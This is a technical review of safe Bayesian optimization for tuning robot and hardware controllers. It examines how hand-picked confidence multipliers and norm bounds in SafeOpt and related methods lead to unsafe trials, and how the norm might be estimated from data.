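In a hardware experiment, GoSafeOpt tuned a robot arm to follow a path close to a wall that the arm could damage itself by hitting. With a multiplier of 3, it had no unsafe trials in three runs of 50 trials each. GoSafeOpt also tries settings outside the certified set, but it monitors the arm during each trial and switches to a known safe setting if the arm gets too close to the wall. A SafeOpt variant without this feature, also with a multiplier of 3, was safe in all three of its runs. The controller that GoSafeOpt found followed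 the path better than the manufacturer's reference settings.

In the motor experiment, Wang and colleagues counted 39 threshold violations over five runs of 100 trials each. In most, the motor responded more slowly or overshot more than the performance threshold allowed. Some exceeded a limit on the remaining speed error. Wang and colleagues report no violation of the limit on control energy, which protects the hardware from excessive current. The best controller cut the overshoot from 11.8 to 1.0 radians per second.

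This record supports the view that the threshold in a safe search is often some distance from real harm, which the theory leaves out. A user who sets h well above the level at which something breaks, starts from a controller with a wide safety margin and runs only a few dozen trials can tolerate bounds that sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues recommend a larger β where trials are cheap, and looser performance thresholds where trials are expensive and the hardware has its own protection. For a drone, which a single bad controller can crash, they advise against relying on the search algorithm alone and suggest adding physical interlocks, an emergency shutdown or a separate safety filter.

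However, three runs without an accident are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 63 percent per run. Even the largest multiplier in the table, β = 4, did not prevent every failure, and about 0.1 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials in the simulated reaching task were unsafe. The scores in that task did not vary smoothly, and the team had already switched to a kernel that allows rougher functions.

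Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β would have avoided these failures but slowed the search, so the choice depends on the task and the user's "appetite for unsafe evaluations". In their theorem, the user expresses that appetite by choosing δ, which then determines β. In their experiments, they chose β directly, and the δ values corresponding to β = 3 and β = 4 are unknown.

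## Do hand-picked multipliers lead to unsafe trials?

A simulation can measure how often a hand-picked β fails. The experimenter runs the search thousands of times on a function whose true scores are known, with fresh noise each time, and counts the failures. Fiedler and colleagues did this in 2024 for β = 2, the value used in the quadrotor flights.

The first experiment tested only the bounds, without any search. It used 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, all with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.14. For each function, it simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random options, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The GP had the correct kernel and noise level. A data set counted as a failure if the true function left the band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) anywhere on a fine grid.

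The bounds failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882. If every function had the same failure rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 45. The largest standard deviation possible with this average is about 4,450, which would occur if the bounds always failed for some functions and never failed for the others. The measured value is so close to this maximum that at least 70 of the 100 functions must have had failure rates below 20 percent or above 80 percent.

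All 100 functions had the same norm, so their shape determined which ones failed. An error gets close to its theoretical limit only when the function varies in ways that the data have missed, and a user with one robot cannot tell in advance whether its score function varies this way.

It is not certain where the failures occurred. In an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler and colleagues gave the same numbers but said they checked the functions from −2 to 2, with data only between 0 and 1. If the code did that, many of the failures may lie outside the measured range, where a search confined to a safe set would rarely go.

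### From a broken bound to an unsafe trial

A wrong bound does harm only when it is a lower bound that is too high and the search relies on it to admit an unsafe option. In the earlier example, where low(x) = 0.8 and L = 2, SafeOpt admits every option within 0.4 of x. If the true score at x is only 0.5, an option 0.35 away may score as low as −0.2.

To see how often this happens, the team ran the original SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with β = 2. They set everything else correctly or cautiously. L was 1.1 times the function's steepest slope, and the GP again had the right kernel and noise level. The threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average score. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe option in 2,862 of the runs.

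Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the fixed β with the thesis bound, recomputed in each round with δ = 0.01, and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. Both the algorithm and the bound already existed, but they knew of no earlier test of the two together. With the true norm of 10, none of 10,000 runs on the same function was unsafe. With an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, when there should be about 100 at most with δ = 0.01.

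According to an appendix in the published version, the team chose this function because it produced many violations. Its counts match those of the worst function in the comparison of 100 functions below, so 28.62 percent is a worst case, not a typical rate. Fiedler and colleagues defend the choice because safety has to hold for every function in the class, and they add that luck cannot explain the result over so many runs. Both points are sound, and a single function is enough to refute the idea that β = 2 guarantees safety. The other 99 functions are more informative about how often a user should expect violations.

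### The price of a valid multiplier

The larger comparison ran each setting 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. Each run lasted only 20 rounds because trials on real hardware are expensive. A run counts as unsafe if it had at least one unsafe trial. Final performance is the value of the option the search ended up preferring, on a scale from the threshold (0 percent) to the function's maximum (100 percent).

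| | β = 2 | Computed β, assumed norm 2.5 | Computed β, true norm 10 | Computed β, assumed norm 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Unsafe runs, all functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

With the true norm, SafeOpt was safe in all one million runs, but in almost a third of them it never got started because the margin at the first measurement was too large. The GP's noise variance was 0.01, so σ(x) at the measured option is about 0.1 after one trial. A computed β is always larger than the assumed norm, so the margin there is at least 1 for a norm of 10 and at least 2 for a norm of 20, compared with 0.2 for β = 2.

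Overestimating the norm by a factor of two more than doubles the share of runs that never start. Since engineers have no reliable way to bound the norm, an error of that size would be a good result in practice. The loss in final performance looks mild by comparison, probably largely because of the setup. The figures are roughly consistent with stalled runs ending at about 71 percent and all other runs at about 89 percent. Stalled runs can do that well because the team picked its starting options from the safe stretch around the function's maximum. An engineer who starts from a mediocre controller would lose more.

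Compared with β = 2, an assumed norm of 2.5 cut the share of unsafe runs from 3.95 to 0.859 percent, with no loss of performance and only slightly more stalled runs. But the unsafe rate for the worst function only halved, while the overall rate fell by a factor of 4.6.

This column is also the closest the study comes to testing multipliers of 3 and 4, which practitioners use as often as 2. For the single function, the paper describes the simulated noise as normal with standard deviation 0.1, and the formula gives a β of at least 5.5. For the larger comparison, it describes the noise as uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, which gives a β of about 3. The worst function's counts are the same in both places, so it is unclear which description applies. Under either description, a multiplier of about 3 or more led to unsafe trials in more than one run in eight on that function.

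### Safe for one function, unsafe for another

For random draws from the GP, the risk of an unsafe trial at β = 2 is at most 2.3 percent per trial, which adds up to about 45 percent over 20 rounds. The observed average was far lower, at 3.95 percent.

However, a user with only one function could treat the 3.95 percent average as the risk of a run only if every function had failed equally often. The worst function failed in 28.62 percent of its runs, about seven times the average. The figures do not show how many functions had failures, but since none had a higher rate than that, at least 14 must have had some. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the minimum is 7, and the worst function alone accounted for about 16 percent of all the unsafe runs.

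Fifty safe runs on one robot are good evidence that the same robot will be safe on the same task with the same settings. They are much weaker evidence about a different robot with the same β, because its score function may have a less favorable shape. The published successes with β = 2 and β = 3 come from different machines, with only a few runs on each, so the next machine could still fail even if all of those successes are genuine.

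### The right formula with the wrong length-scale

Real-β-SafeOpt was safe because the team gave it the correct kernel. In another test, they generated functions with a Matérn kernel and gave the GP a length-scale four times too long, keeping the norm bound of 10 and δ = 0.01. Of all runs, 12.57 percent were unsafe, more than twelve times the 1 percent that δ allows. That is about three times the average for β = 2 with the right kernel, but the comparison is rough because the functions came from a different class.

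The paper also reports that the worst function in this test had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000. Either this figure or the average must be wrong, because the worst function cannot fail less often than the average. Both the early and the published versions contain this conflict. Both figures are far above 1 percent, so the conclusion holds whichever is right.

The one-trial example shows how a length-scale that is too long makes the safety check unreliable. Suppose the trial at x = 0 returned 1 and the true length-scale is 0.25, but the GP uses 1. The table compares the predictions at x = 0.5 under both length-scales.

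| Length-scale in the GP | μ(0.5) | σ(0.5) | Largest β at which x = 0.5 passes with h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 1 (four times too long) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.83 |

Under the correct model, the data give almost no information about the score at x = 0.5. The wrong model predicts a good score there with only half the uncertainty, so the error both raises the prediction and shrinks the margin.

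The formula for β does not correct for this, because its norm bound refers to the kernel in the GP. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which the paper uses elsewhere, a function's norm can grow up to eightfold when the length-scale becomes four times longer. So if a bound of 10 was right for the true kernel, the GP's kernel could have needed a bound as high as 80. With a bound that high, the search would almost certainly not have started. As an earlier section explained, there may be no finite bound at all for squared-exponential kernels.

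Errors in the other direction reduce performance. With a length-scale one fifth of the true one, SafeOpt found worse options than with the correct one. When the length-scale was correct, using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length-scale matters more than the type of kernel.

### Tests by other groups

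Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), at King's College London, had already found much the same pattern in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, where they used SafeOpt as the baseline for their own method. Their safety function was a sum of ten kernel bumps with a norm of 1.69, and an option was unsafe if its value fell below 0. Each test averaged results over 1,000 simulated experiments. SafeOpt computed β from a norm bound, and they varied that bound and the length-scale.

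With the right length-scale and a bound at or above the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials in 20 rounds of noiseless measurement. When the bound was too low or the length-scale was three times too long, it made more unsafe trials than the test allowed. In a longer run with the long length-scale, the cumulative share of unsafe trials stayed above 30 percent for much of the search and fell only as data accumulated.

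SafeOpt also scored higher with the wrong length-scale than with the correct model, where it found options worth about 83 percent of the best possible score. Someone who compares settings by the quality of the final controller, without counting violations, would therefore prefer the unsafe one.

Zhang and colleagues then added measurement noise and raised the norm bound to ten times the true norm. With the right length-scale, SafeOpt met the safety requirement. With a length-scale three times too long, even this larger bound was enough only when the noise was large, because more noise widens the margins.

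*PACSBO* (2024) reports failures of the same kind in simulation. When the assumed norm was too small, SafeOpt could not correct it and tried unsafe options. SafeOpt also explored more slowly than *PACSBO*'s proposed method when the assumed norm was 10 and the true norm was 2.

These results agree with one another and with the theory, but they all come from people who propose a replacement for SafeOpt and so have a reason to look for settings in which it fails. The failures are real, since the code ran on functions whose true scores were known, but the failure rates may not be typical. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and in *PACSBO* also use computed multipliers with wrong inputs, so the direct evidence on hand-picked multipliers is the column for β = 2.

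### Are the test functions too hard?

Practitioners could object that functions of norm 10 are harder than the ones they meet. The team combined a random subset of standard building blocks for the kernel's function class, using random weights, and rescaled the result to the chosen norm. In a random draw from the GP, these weights would follow a standard normal distribution, and the squared norm would be the sum of their squares. A draw with 25 building blocks would therefore have a norm of about 5, and one with 100 would have a norm of about 10. If the test functions used fewer than about 100, they varied more than the GP expected.

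A user can partly compensate for this by raising the prior variance, which widens the margins much as a larger β does. So the test shows what happens when β = 2 is combined with a prior variance too small for the function, not that β = 2 is unsafe in itself. A user has no sure way of knowing whether the prior variance is too small.

How the team generated the functions also matters. Fiedler and colleagues note that functions built this way look bumpier than sums of randomly placed kernel bumps and seem harder for the uncertainty bounds, so they used both methods in their performance experiments.

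Fiedler and colleagues set the safety threshold h at 0.2 standard deviations below each function's average to make the task challenging while leaving some safe options. If the scores were normally distributed, about 42 percent of options would be unsafe. A run counts as unsafe whether a score falls just below h or far below it, so the figures do not show how many of the failures would have been serious.

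The test was also easier than practice because the GP had the right kernel and noise level, and the team calculated L from the function itself. Real users have to estimate all of these, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm.

The correct L also protected SafeOpt. Many practitioners lack this protection because they use the popular GP-only rule, which has no Lipschitz constant. In the one-trial example, the GP-only rule with β = 2 certifies options up to 0.46 from the trial. The original rule would stop at 0.08 with L = 10, the steepest slope that a norm of 10 allows. A function of norm 10 that scores exactly 1 at x = 0 could be as low as −3.4 at x = 0.46. Fiedler and colleagues did not test the GP-only rule, but on functions like theirs it would probably produce more unsafe runs than the 3.95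 percent in the table.

It is hard to say how these effects balance out for a typical robot. Nobody knows the norm of a real quadrotor's score function, so 10 could be high or low for it. It is safest to read the failure rates as examples of what can happen with β = 2 rather than as predictions.

### Is a tuned multiplier a fair comparison?

The table lists a fixed β alongside computed ones, but Fiedler and colleagues say their performance cannot be meaningfully compared. If a user finds a good β by trial and error, those trials count as part of the method and may have been unsafe. If the user picks β from experience, the search is no longer guaranteed to avoid violations. In their view, SafeOpt with a hand-picked β is a "cautious" form of Bayesian optimization, which tries to limit unsafe trials but does not rule them out.

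A practitioner could argue that, when a task requires only cautious behavior, a method that is unsafe in 3.95 percent of runs is preferable to one that fails to start in 30 percent. That is probably true for a robot that can fall onto a mat. A tuned β may also be better than the table suggests, because the user would choose it for a particular machine instead of applying the same value of 2 to a hundred unrelated functions. Evidence for that would have to come from an accurate simulator or from earlier runs on the same machine, and neither helps with the first patient or the first prototype.

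Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has worked in many applications and do not think their results contradict this. They conclude that the method, as people actually use it, is cautious but does not ensure hard safety. This seems right, though it is a weaker claim than the title of their experiment on "safety issues" might suggest. It allows for β = 2 or β = 3 where an occasional violation is acceptable, but such violations are often unacceptable in the medical and aerospace uses that motivated the field.

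Their 2025 paper, which contains no new experiments, presents the argument to control engineers, for whom an unsafe option may be a controller setting that makes the system unstable. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that heuristics caught on because the 2010 formula has very large constants and the 2017 formula is hard to evaluate. Easily computed bounds have since removed these obstacles, but a norm bound is still needed. As long as safety depends on one, they write, engineers cannot currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

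The critique has had little visible effect on the choice of β. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues still find that most applications use a constant such as 2 or 3. They agree that such values often void the guarantees but may still produce useful cautious behavior. The review is not entirely independent of the critique, since Fiedler and colleagues thank one of the review's authors for helpful discussions.

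The review also mentions an application in which Wischnewski and co-authors, who used β = 2, reported safety violations in 2019 and traced them to wrong GP settings. Many teams now fix the kernel settings before the first trial and choose a rough Matérn kernel with a short length-scale, which guards against the error that did the most damage in the length-scale test. But Stenger and colleagues point out that it is not always clear how to determine these settings when the function is truly unknown.

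## Can the multiplier be worked out from data during the run?

All the valid formulas for β require a bound B on the function norm, which is the hardest input to supply. A user can estimate the noise level by repeating a trial and calculate the information gain from the trial locations. But the norm depends on the kernel and on the whole function, including the parts the search never visits. For example, the sine wave sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 has a norm of 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 under three Matérn kernels, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler report in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). An engineer who knows the wave's amplitude and frequency may still have no idea which of these values to use for B. Theory papers usually assume that B is known, and Teutsch and colleagues cite six that do so, from 2010 to 2025.

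Estimating B from the trials is impossible without further assumptions, because functions of arbitrarily large norm fit any finite set of measurements.

### A dip between the measurements

Suppose the options run from 0 to 1 and the kernel is the Matérn-3/2 kernel with length-scale ℓ = 0.1, the usual setting in tests of the two random-function estimators below:

k(x, x′) = (1 + √3·r/ℓ) exp(−√3·r/ℓ), where r is the distance between x and x′.

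Five noiseless trials at x = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 return 0.14, 0.48, 1, 0.48 and 0.14. All five are safe because the threshold is 0. The smallest-norm function that fits them is a single kernel bump of height 1 centered at x = 0.5. Its norm is 1, and its value at x = 0.55 is 0.78.

Subtracting a smooth dip of depth 1 centered at 0.55 lowers the score there to −0.22, which is unsafe. The dip has the shape of one full period of a cosine and is exactly zero outside a short interval, so none of the five measurements changes.

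For this kernel, the norm of a function on a line is

‖f‖² = (1/4λ³) ∫ (λ⁴f² + 2λ²f′² + f″²) dx, with λ = √3/ℓ.

The last term is large for a narrow dip because the function has to bend sharply. Since the dip is zero at every measured option, its squared norm adds to the original bump's.

| Width of the dip | Score at x = 0.55 | Norm of the function |
|---|---|---|
| no dip | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | −0.22 | 3.5 |
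| 0.04 | −0.22 | 12.3 |
| 0.02 | −0.22 | 34.3 |

Each further halving of the width multiplies the norm by about 2.8, without limit, so the five results are compatible with every norm from 1 upward. The lower end of that range is the norm of the GP's prediction, which is easy to compute and, without noise, can only grow as trials are added. With noise, even this lower bound is uncertain, because the prediction fits some of the noise and its norm can exceed the true function's norm.

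Re-estimating the length-scale does not reveal the dip either. In *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) give an example of a function that is almost linear except for one bump, which contains its maximum. Their measurements missed the bump, and the estimated length-scales were much longer than the true one, even though the prior gave more weight to short ones. The band of two standard deviations then did not contain the true function. They attribute this to the GP's assumption that a function varies at a similar rate everywhere, which means that measurements from a smooth part also count as evidence about the rest.

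Every method for finding B from data must therefore assume that such dips are impossible, or at least rare. *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS. The Paley-Wiener and standard Sobolev space cases* (2025) reduces its problem to a probabilistic bound on the norm for two families of functions. Functions in one family contain no frequencies above a fixed limit, which excludes a dip confined to a short interval. An engineer might know such a limit for a vibration signal, but rarely for the way a robot's score depends on its controller gains.

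### Guess, then double

Srinivas and colleagues suggested guessing B and doubling it whenever the data contradict the guess. This is sensible in ordinary optimization, where a bad guess only wastes some trials.

In the dip example, a user who starts with B = 1 gets a margin of 0.40 at x = 0.55. The lower bound there is 0.38, so the option passes and the search tries it. The result is −0.22, far below the band, so the user learns that B was too small only after an unsafe trial. Any function that fits all six results has a norm of at least 2.7, so the user doubles B twice, to 4. This is enough for the dip of width 0.10 but not for the narrower ones, so the next failure may also be unexpected.

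The 2019 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues shortens the length-scale and raises the norm bound without waiting for the data to contradict the current values, but slowly enough that the search still converges to the best option. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) has the same goal and gives tighter bounds. Both papers guarantee performance but not safety. The confidence bounds may be wrong until the schedule reaches the true norm, and the algorithm cannot detect when the schedule has reached it.

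### Random functions through the measured points

*PACSBO*, by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, estimates B before each trial. A small neural network, trained beforehand on artificial functions of known norm, gives an initial estimate from the norm of the GP's prediction and a measure of how densely the trials cover the range.

The algorithm then checks the guess against random functions that pass through the measurements, up to noise. Each is a sum of kernel bumps, 100 in the experiments. The data fix the weights of the bumps at measured options, and the other weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, on bumps at random locations. The algorithm accepts B only if it is at least

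average norm of the q random functions + (largest − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)).

If the guess fails the test, the algorithm draws more random functions, and if that does not help, it multiplies B by a safety factor.

The extra term accounts for having only q samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, B is then at least the true average norm of the random functions with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee covers only the random functions, whose distribution the user chose. Applying it to the robot's function requires assuming that the function's true norm is no larger than that average. *PACSBO* acknowledges that this assumption can fail, particularly if the true norm is very large, the trials are few and the range of random weights is too narrow.

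In a test on a function of norm 1, the accepted B had to exceed 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is loosest at the start, when a large multiplier is most likely to stop the search. In the dip example, a bound of 5.71 would cover the dip of width 0.10, which has norm 3.5, but not the dip of width 0.04. By 50 measurements the bound would fall to 1.71, although 50 randomly chosen options miss a given interval of width 0.02 more than a third of the time.

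In one comparison with SafeOpt, the team deliberately made the random weights too small, and *PACSBO* still stayed safe, apparently because of the network's guess. The formal bound was of little use in that test. In a hardware test, the algorithm tuned two gains of a controller that keeps a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, and had no failures in 15 trials. The paper does not prove that the whole search is safe, and leaves that to later work.

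### From the average to a high percentile

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by Tokmak, Krishnan and others, gives such a proof and replaces the average with a ranking. The method draws 1,000 random functions through the data, sorts them by norm, discards those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The number discarded depends on how sure the user wants to be. With the paper's settings it is nearly 80, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile of the norms. A recurrent neural network also sets a minimum for B, which can raise B but is not part of the guarantee.

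The guarantee also rests on a different assumption, that the true norm is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the random norms. If so, with 99 percent confidence in the sampling, B is high enough with probability at least 90 percent. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the noise, the stated chance that every trial is safe is about 89 percent, well below the 99 percent that the same δ gives a user who knows the norm.

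The paper acknowledges that treating the norm of a robot's fixed score function as a random draw puts the method "essentially" in the Bayesian setting, and that the user would need access to whatever process generated the function. It argues that a guessed B is also prior knowledge, and a cruder kind because it ignores the data. This is a fair argument against picking B = 5 from habit, but it does not help someone who needs a guarantee for one machine.

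The proof's extension from one round to all rounds also looks doubtful. It never lets B rise, so it always uses the smallest estimate so far. (The printed pseudocode has this comparison reversed, which would keep B infinite.) The smallest estimate is too low if any one of the estimates is, and the proof for a single round does not cover that. A surprising measurement late in the run also cannot raise B, which is the opposite of guess-and-double.

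The printed formula for β is also inconsistent with the paper's GP formulas. In the experiments, its noise term corresponds to a model noise variance of 0.01, while the GP formulas use 0.0001. After one trial, the printed term adds 0.37 to B, compared with 4.3 under the thesis bound. If the code follows the printed formula, the theorem does not cover the experiments.

The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions with norms between 1 and 10, while the rule allows up to about 20 such failures. The team built the test functions from 100 to 1,000 randomly placed bumps with random weights, much as it built the random functions used for the estimate. The test therefore provides little evidence about functions that are nearly constant except for one sharp feature.

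For the dip example, the method's typical random function has 500 bumps. Before fitting, its squared norm averages about 167, so its norm is near 13, and fitting it to data like these would lower the norm. The resulting B would easily cover the dip of width 0.10, would be marginal for the dip of width 0.04, and would not cover the dip of width 0.02. A user can make B larger by allowing more bumps or larger weights, but choosing those settings again means guessing how rough the function is.

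The method also uses B instead of SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant to limit how far the function can fall between two options. This leaves one fewer quantity to guess, but an estimate of B that is too low now weakens both parts of the safety check.

### Extrapolating the norm

Another approach is to try to extrapolate the prediction's norm, which rises toward the true norm as noiseless measurements become denser. Wenzel and colleagues provide a basis for this by showing that if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the missing part of the norm shrinks as a power of h, the largest distance from any option to the nearest measured one.

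Their simpler algorithm computes the squared norm for several increasingly dense grids, fits the curve c − c′hᵇ, and returns √c as the estimate. The other algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It fits a power law to the changes between successive predictions, extrapolates the changes to infinitely many grids, and sums them.

The extra assumption is that the function is smooth, but the user need not know how smooth. The convergence theorem is exact in the limit, while the algorithms stop at a finite grid. Wenzel and colleagues therefore call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" and compare this to using a normal approximation in statistics.

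On test functions in one dimension, with up to 513 points, most estimates agree with the exact norm to three or more digits. For the sine wave under the second kernel, the true norm is 21.192, the estimate is 21.190 and the upper bound is 21.288. The paper says that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but one value in its table is too low, at 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. The error is far too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the bound is not guaranteed.

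The team also tested the method on a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The controller solves a slow optimization problem at every step, and the team wanted to replace it with a fast approximation of known accuracy. With the estimated norm of 46.0, the error bound for an approximation built from 50 random points held at every point of a 100 by 100 grid.

This application suits the method because the engineer can evaluate the original controller anywhere, without noise or danger. In a safe search, measurements are noisy and cannot be taken at unsafe points, and Wenzel and colleagues leave both problems to future work. Their theory also excludes the squared-exponential kernel, and the dense grids limit the method to a few dimensions.

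The cosine-shaped dip is smooth enough to satisfy the method's assumption, so the theorem applies and the extrapolation would eventually find the right norm, but only if some measurements fall inside the dip. With only the five safe results, the norm of the prediction is 1 at every stage, so the extrapolation would return 1. In practice, a starting grid finer than the function's narrowest feature rules out the dip. A user with a simulator can check whether the grid is fine enough by refining it, but on hardware the check may itself require an unsafe trial.

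The 2026 paper classes both random-function methods as probabilistic approaches, and describes that setting as unsuitable for many control applications because the true function is fixed. Tokmak co-authored all three estimators, so this judgment applies to some of Tokmak's own earlier work.

### A separate norm for each region

Two of these methods let the multiplier vary from region to region. A function's norm on part of the range is never larger than its norm on the whole range, and is often much smaller. In the example with the dip of width 0.04, the norm is 1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and 12.3 between 0.5 and 0.7. Under the GP-only rule, with no noise and a single measurement of 1 at x = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 certifies options up to 0.062 away, compared with 0.005 for a multiplier of 12.3. If both local norms were known, a search could therefore take steps more than ten times as long to the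 left as to the right.

*PACSBO* uses three nested regions: the smallest one that contains all the trials, the same region enlarged by 10 percent, and the whole range. Each has its own GP, its own norm estimate and its own multiplier. The algorithm finds a candidate in each and tries the most uncertain of the three.

The 2025 method draws several cubes of increasing size around every measured option and also treats the whole range as a region. With three cubes per trial, 30 trials give 91 regions. For each cube, the method uses only the trials inside, because the local norm gives no information about scores elsewhere. Using fewer trials can raise σ(x), so a local multiplier helps only if the drop in the norm outweighs that increase.

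In a simulated test with a function of norm 5, the algorithm explored more with the cubes than without them, and slightly more again when the cubes were smaller and more numerous. The local method stayed safe and improved the score in all six simulated control tasks, which had one to eight tunable settings. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when the assumed norm was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when it was large.

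Some of that gain comes from the finer grid that the cubes let the algorithm lay around each trial, which would help even if the norm were the same everywhere. For the task with six settings, the team used eight grid points per setting. On a grid over the whole range, neighboring options are then 0.14 apart, farther than the length-scale of 0.1, so a trial gives little information about its neighbors. SafeOpt barely explored on that grid even with a small norm.

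The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the proof applies to each region separately and does not add up the chances of error over all of them. Since a candidate needs to be approved in only one region, the search tends to act on the region with the most optimistic estimate.

A more basic difficulty is that a cube extends past the measured options so that the search can move outward, and the norm inside it depends on the part not yet measured. In the example, a cube from 0.4 to 0.6 contains the dip, but the trials at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 do not reveal it. Local norms remove the penalty for roughness that the user knows to be far away, but they do not detect roughness just ahead.

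Wenzel and colleagues also recommend estimating separate norms. Their reactor controller has both flat and steep parts. Their algorithms would work unchanged on smaller regions, but they did not test this.

### When the length-scale is unknown too

All the estimators so far assume that the user has the right kernel. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, start instead from a whole range of length-scales. The user supplies a prior distribution over length-scales, and the data narrow it to an interval from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the true one with, say, 95 percent probability. The margin uses σ(x) computed with the shortest length-scale, ℓ′, which makes it widen quickly away from the data. In one dimension the multiplier is

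√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ),

where β is the largest valid multiplier for any length-scale in the interval and ‖y‖ is the root of the sum of squared measurements. The last term covers the differences between the predictions that different length-scales give.

With a single measurement of 1 and σₙ = 0.1, that term alone is 20. If ℓ″ is four times ℓ′, the multiplier exceeds 40. In the one-trial example of the earlier sections, the GP-only rule certifies nothing once the multiplier exceeds 9.95. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that their factor takes very high values. In their experiments they keep the shortest length-scale but set β to 2. Their notation puts β under a square root, so this is a multiplier of 1.41.

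They then counted how often measurements fell outside the band on standard data sets. Even with a perfect model, about 16 percent of measurements would fall outside the band at this multiplier if errors are normally distributed.

| Data set | Training points | Shortest plausible length-scale | Most probable length-scale | Average over length-scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
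| House prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The robot-arm results show that the usual routine can fail badly, and that a cautious length-scale can correct much of the failure without a larger multiplier. The added uncertainty is also local, since σ(x) grows mostly between and beyond the data. In the house-price results, however, the band did worse with more data. A likely reason is that the extra data narrowed the interval of length-scales, and with it the margin, faster than the predictions improved.

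The theorem assumes that the function is a random draw from a GP whose length-scale comes from the user's prior. Such draws rarely combine a long smooth stretch with one sharp dip, so the assumption makes the dip improbable without excluding it. A user cannot check the assumption from the trials. As in the 2019 example by Berkenkamp and colleagues, measurements from the smooth part would concentrate the posterior on long length-scales, and the interval would leave out the short one needed to model the dip. Capone and colleagues see no comparable way to narrow the range of length-scales in the frequentist setting and count this in favor of the Bayesian view. For a single robot, it is equally a reason to doubt that the multiplier can be worked out from the data.

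*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) extends this approach to learning several related functions together when the correlation between them is unknown. It also needs a prior, here over the possible correlations.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Data from earlier runs on similar machines may reveal the function's roughness when the current run cannot. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) learns the GP's prior from data collected beforehand instead of relying on settings chosen by hand. It builds on F-PACOH, a method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that keeps the model's uncertainty high where the earlier data are sparse. Rothfuss and colleagues report that, on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, searches with learned priors converged faster and remained safe.

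A learned prior can improve both parts of the margin. If earlier machines all became unstable in the same part of the range, the model can predict instability there before the first trial. When β is picked by hand, fitting the prior to real functions also leaves less guesswork in the prior variance, which scales the margin just as β does.

The dip is excluded only if the new function resembles the earlier ones. Unlike the other assumptions, this one can be tested in part without running the new machine. A user can leave out one earlier task at a time, learn the prior from the rest, and count how often the band misses the task left out. A dozen earlier tasks would reveal a prior that is usually wrong, but not one that fails on one machine in a hundred.

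The earlier data can also be misleading. If they come from safe searches, they contain few measurements near the edge of the safe region, where sharp drops are most likely. F-PACOH is cautious where data are sparse, which helps with options that nobody tried, but it would still miss a narrow dip between options that many earlier users tried.

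## Can safety rest on something other than the multiplier?

Every estimate of B depends on an assumption about unmeasured parts of the function. Some algorithms therefore base safety on something else, such as a slope limit or a count of past failures. Each still needs at least one number that applies to every option.

### A certificate from a single measurement

Fiedler and colleagues followed their 2024 tests of SafeOpt with an alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It picks trials as SafeOpt does, from the expanders and potential maximizers, but it builds the safe set without the GP. If a trial at option x returns the measurement y, LoSBO adds every option x′ for which

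y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest error a measurement can have.

No error exceeds E, so the true score at x is at least y − E. The score at x′ is lower than the score at x by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h. If the starting options are safe and both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ.

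The GP now chooses only among options that are already safe, so a poor β wastes trials but can't cause harm. The user can tune β freely, even during a run, and can also re-estimate the length-scale.

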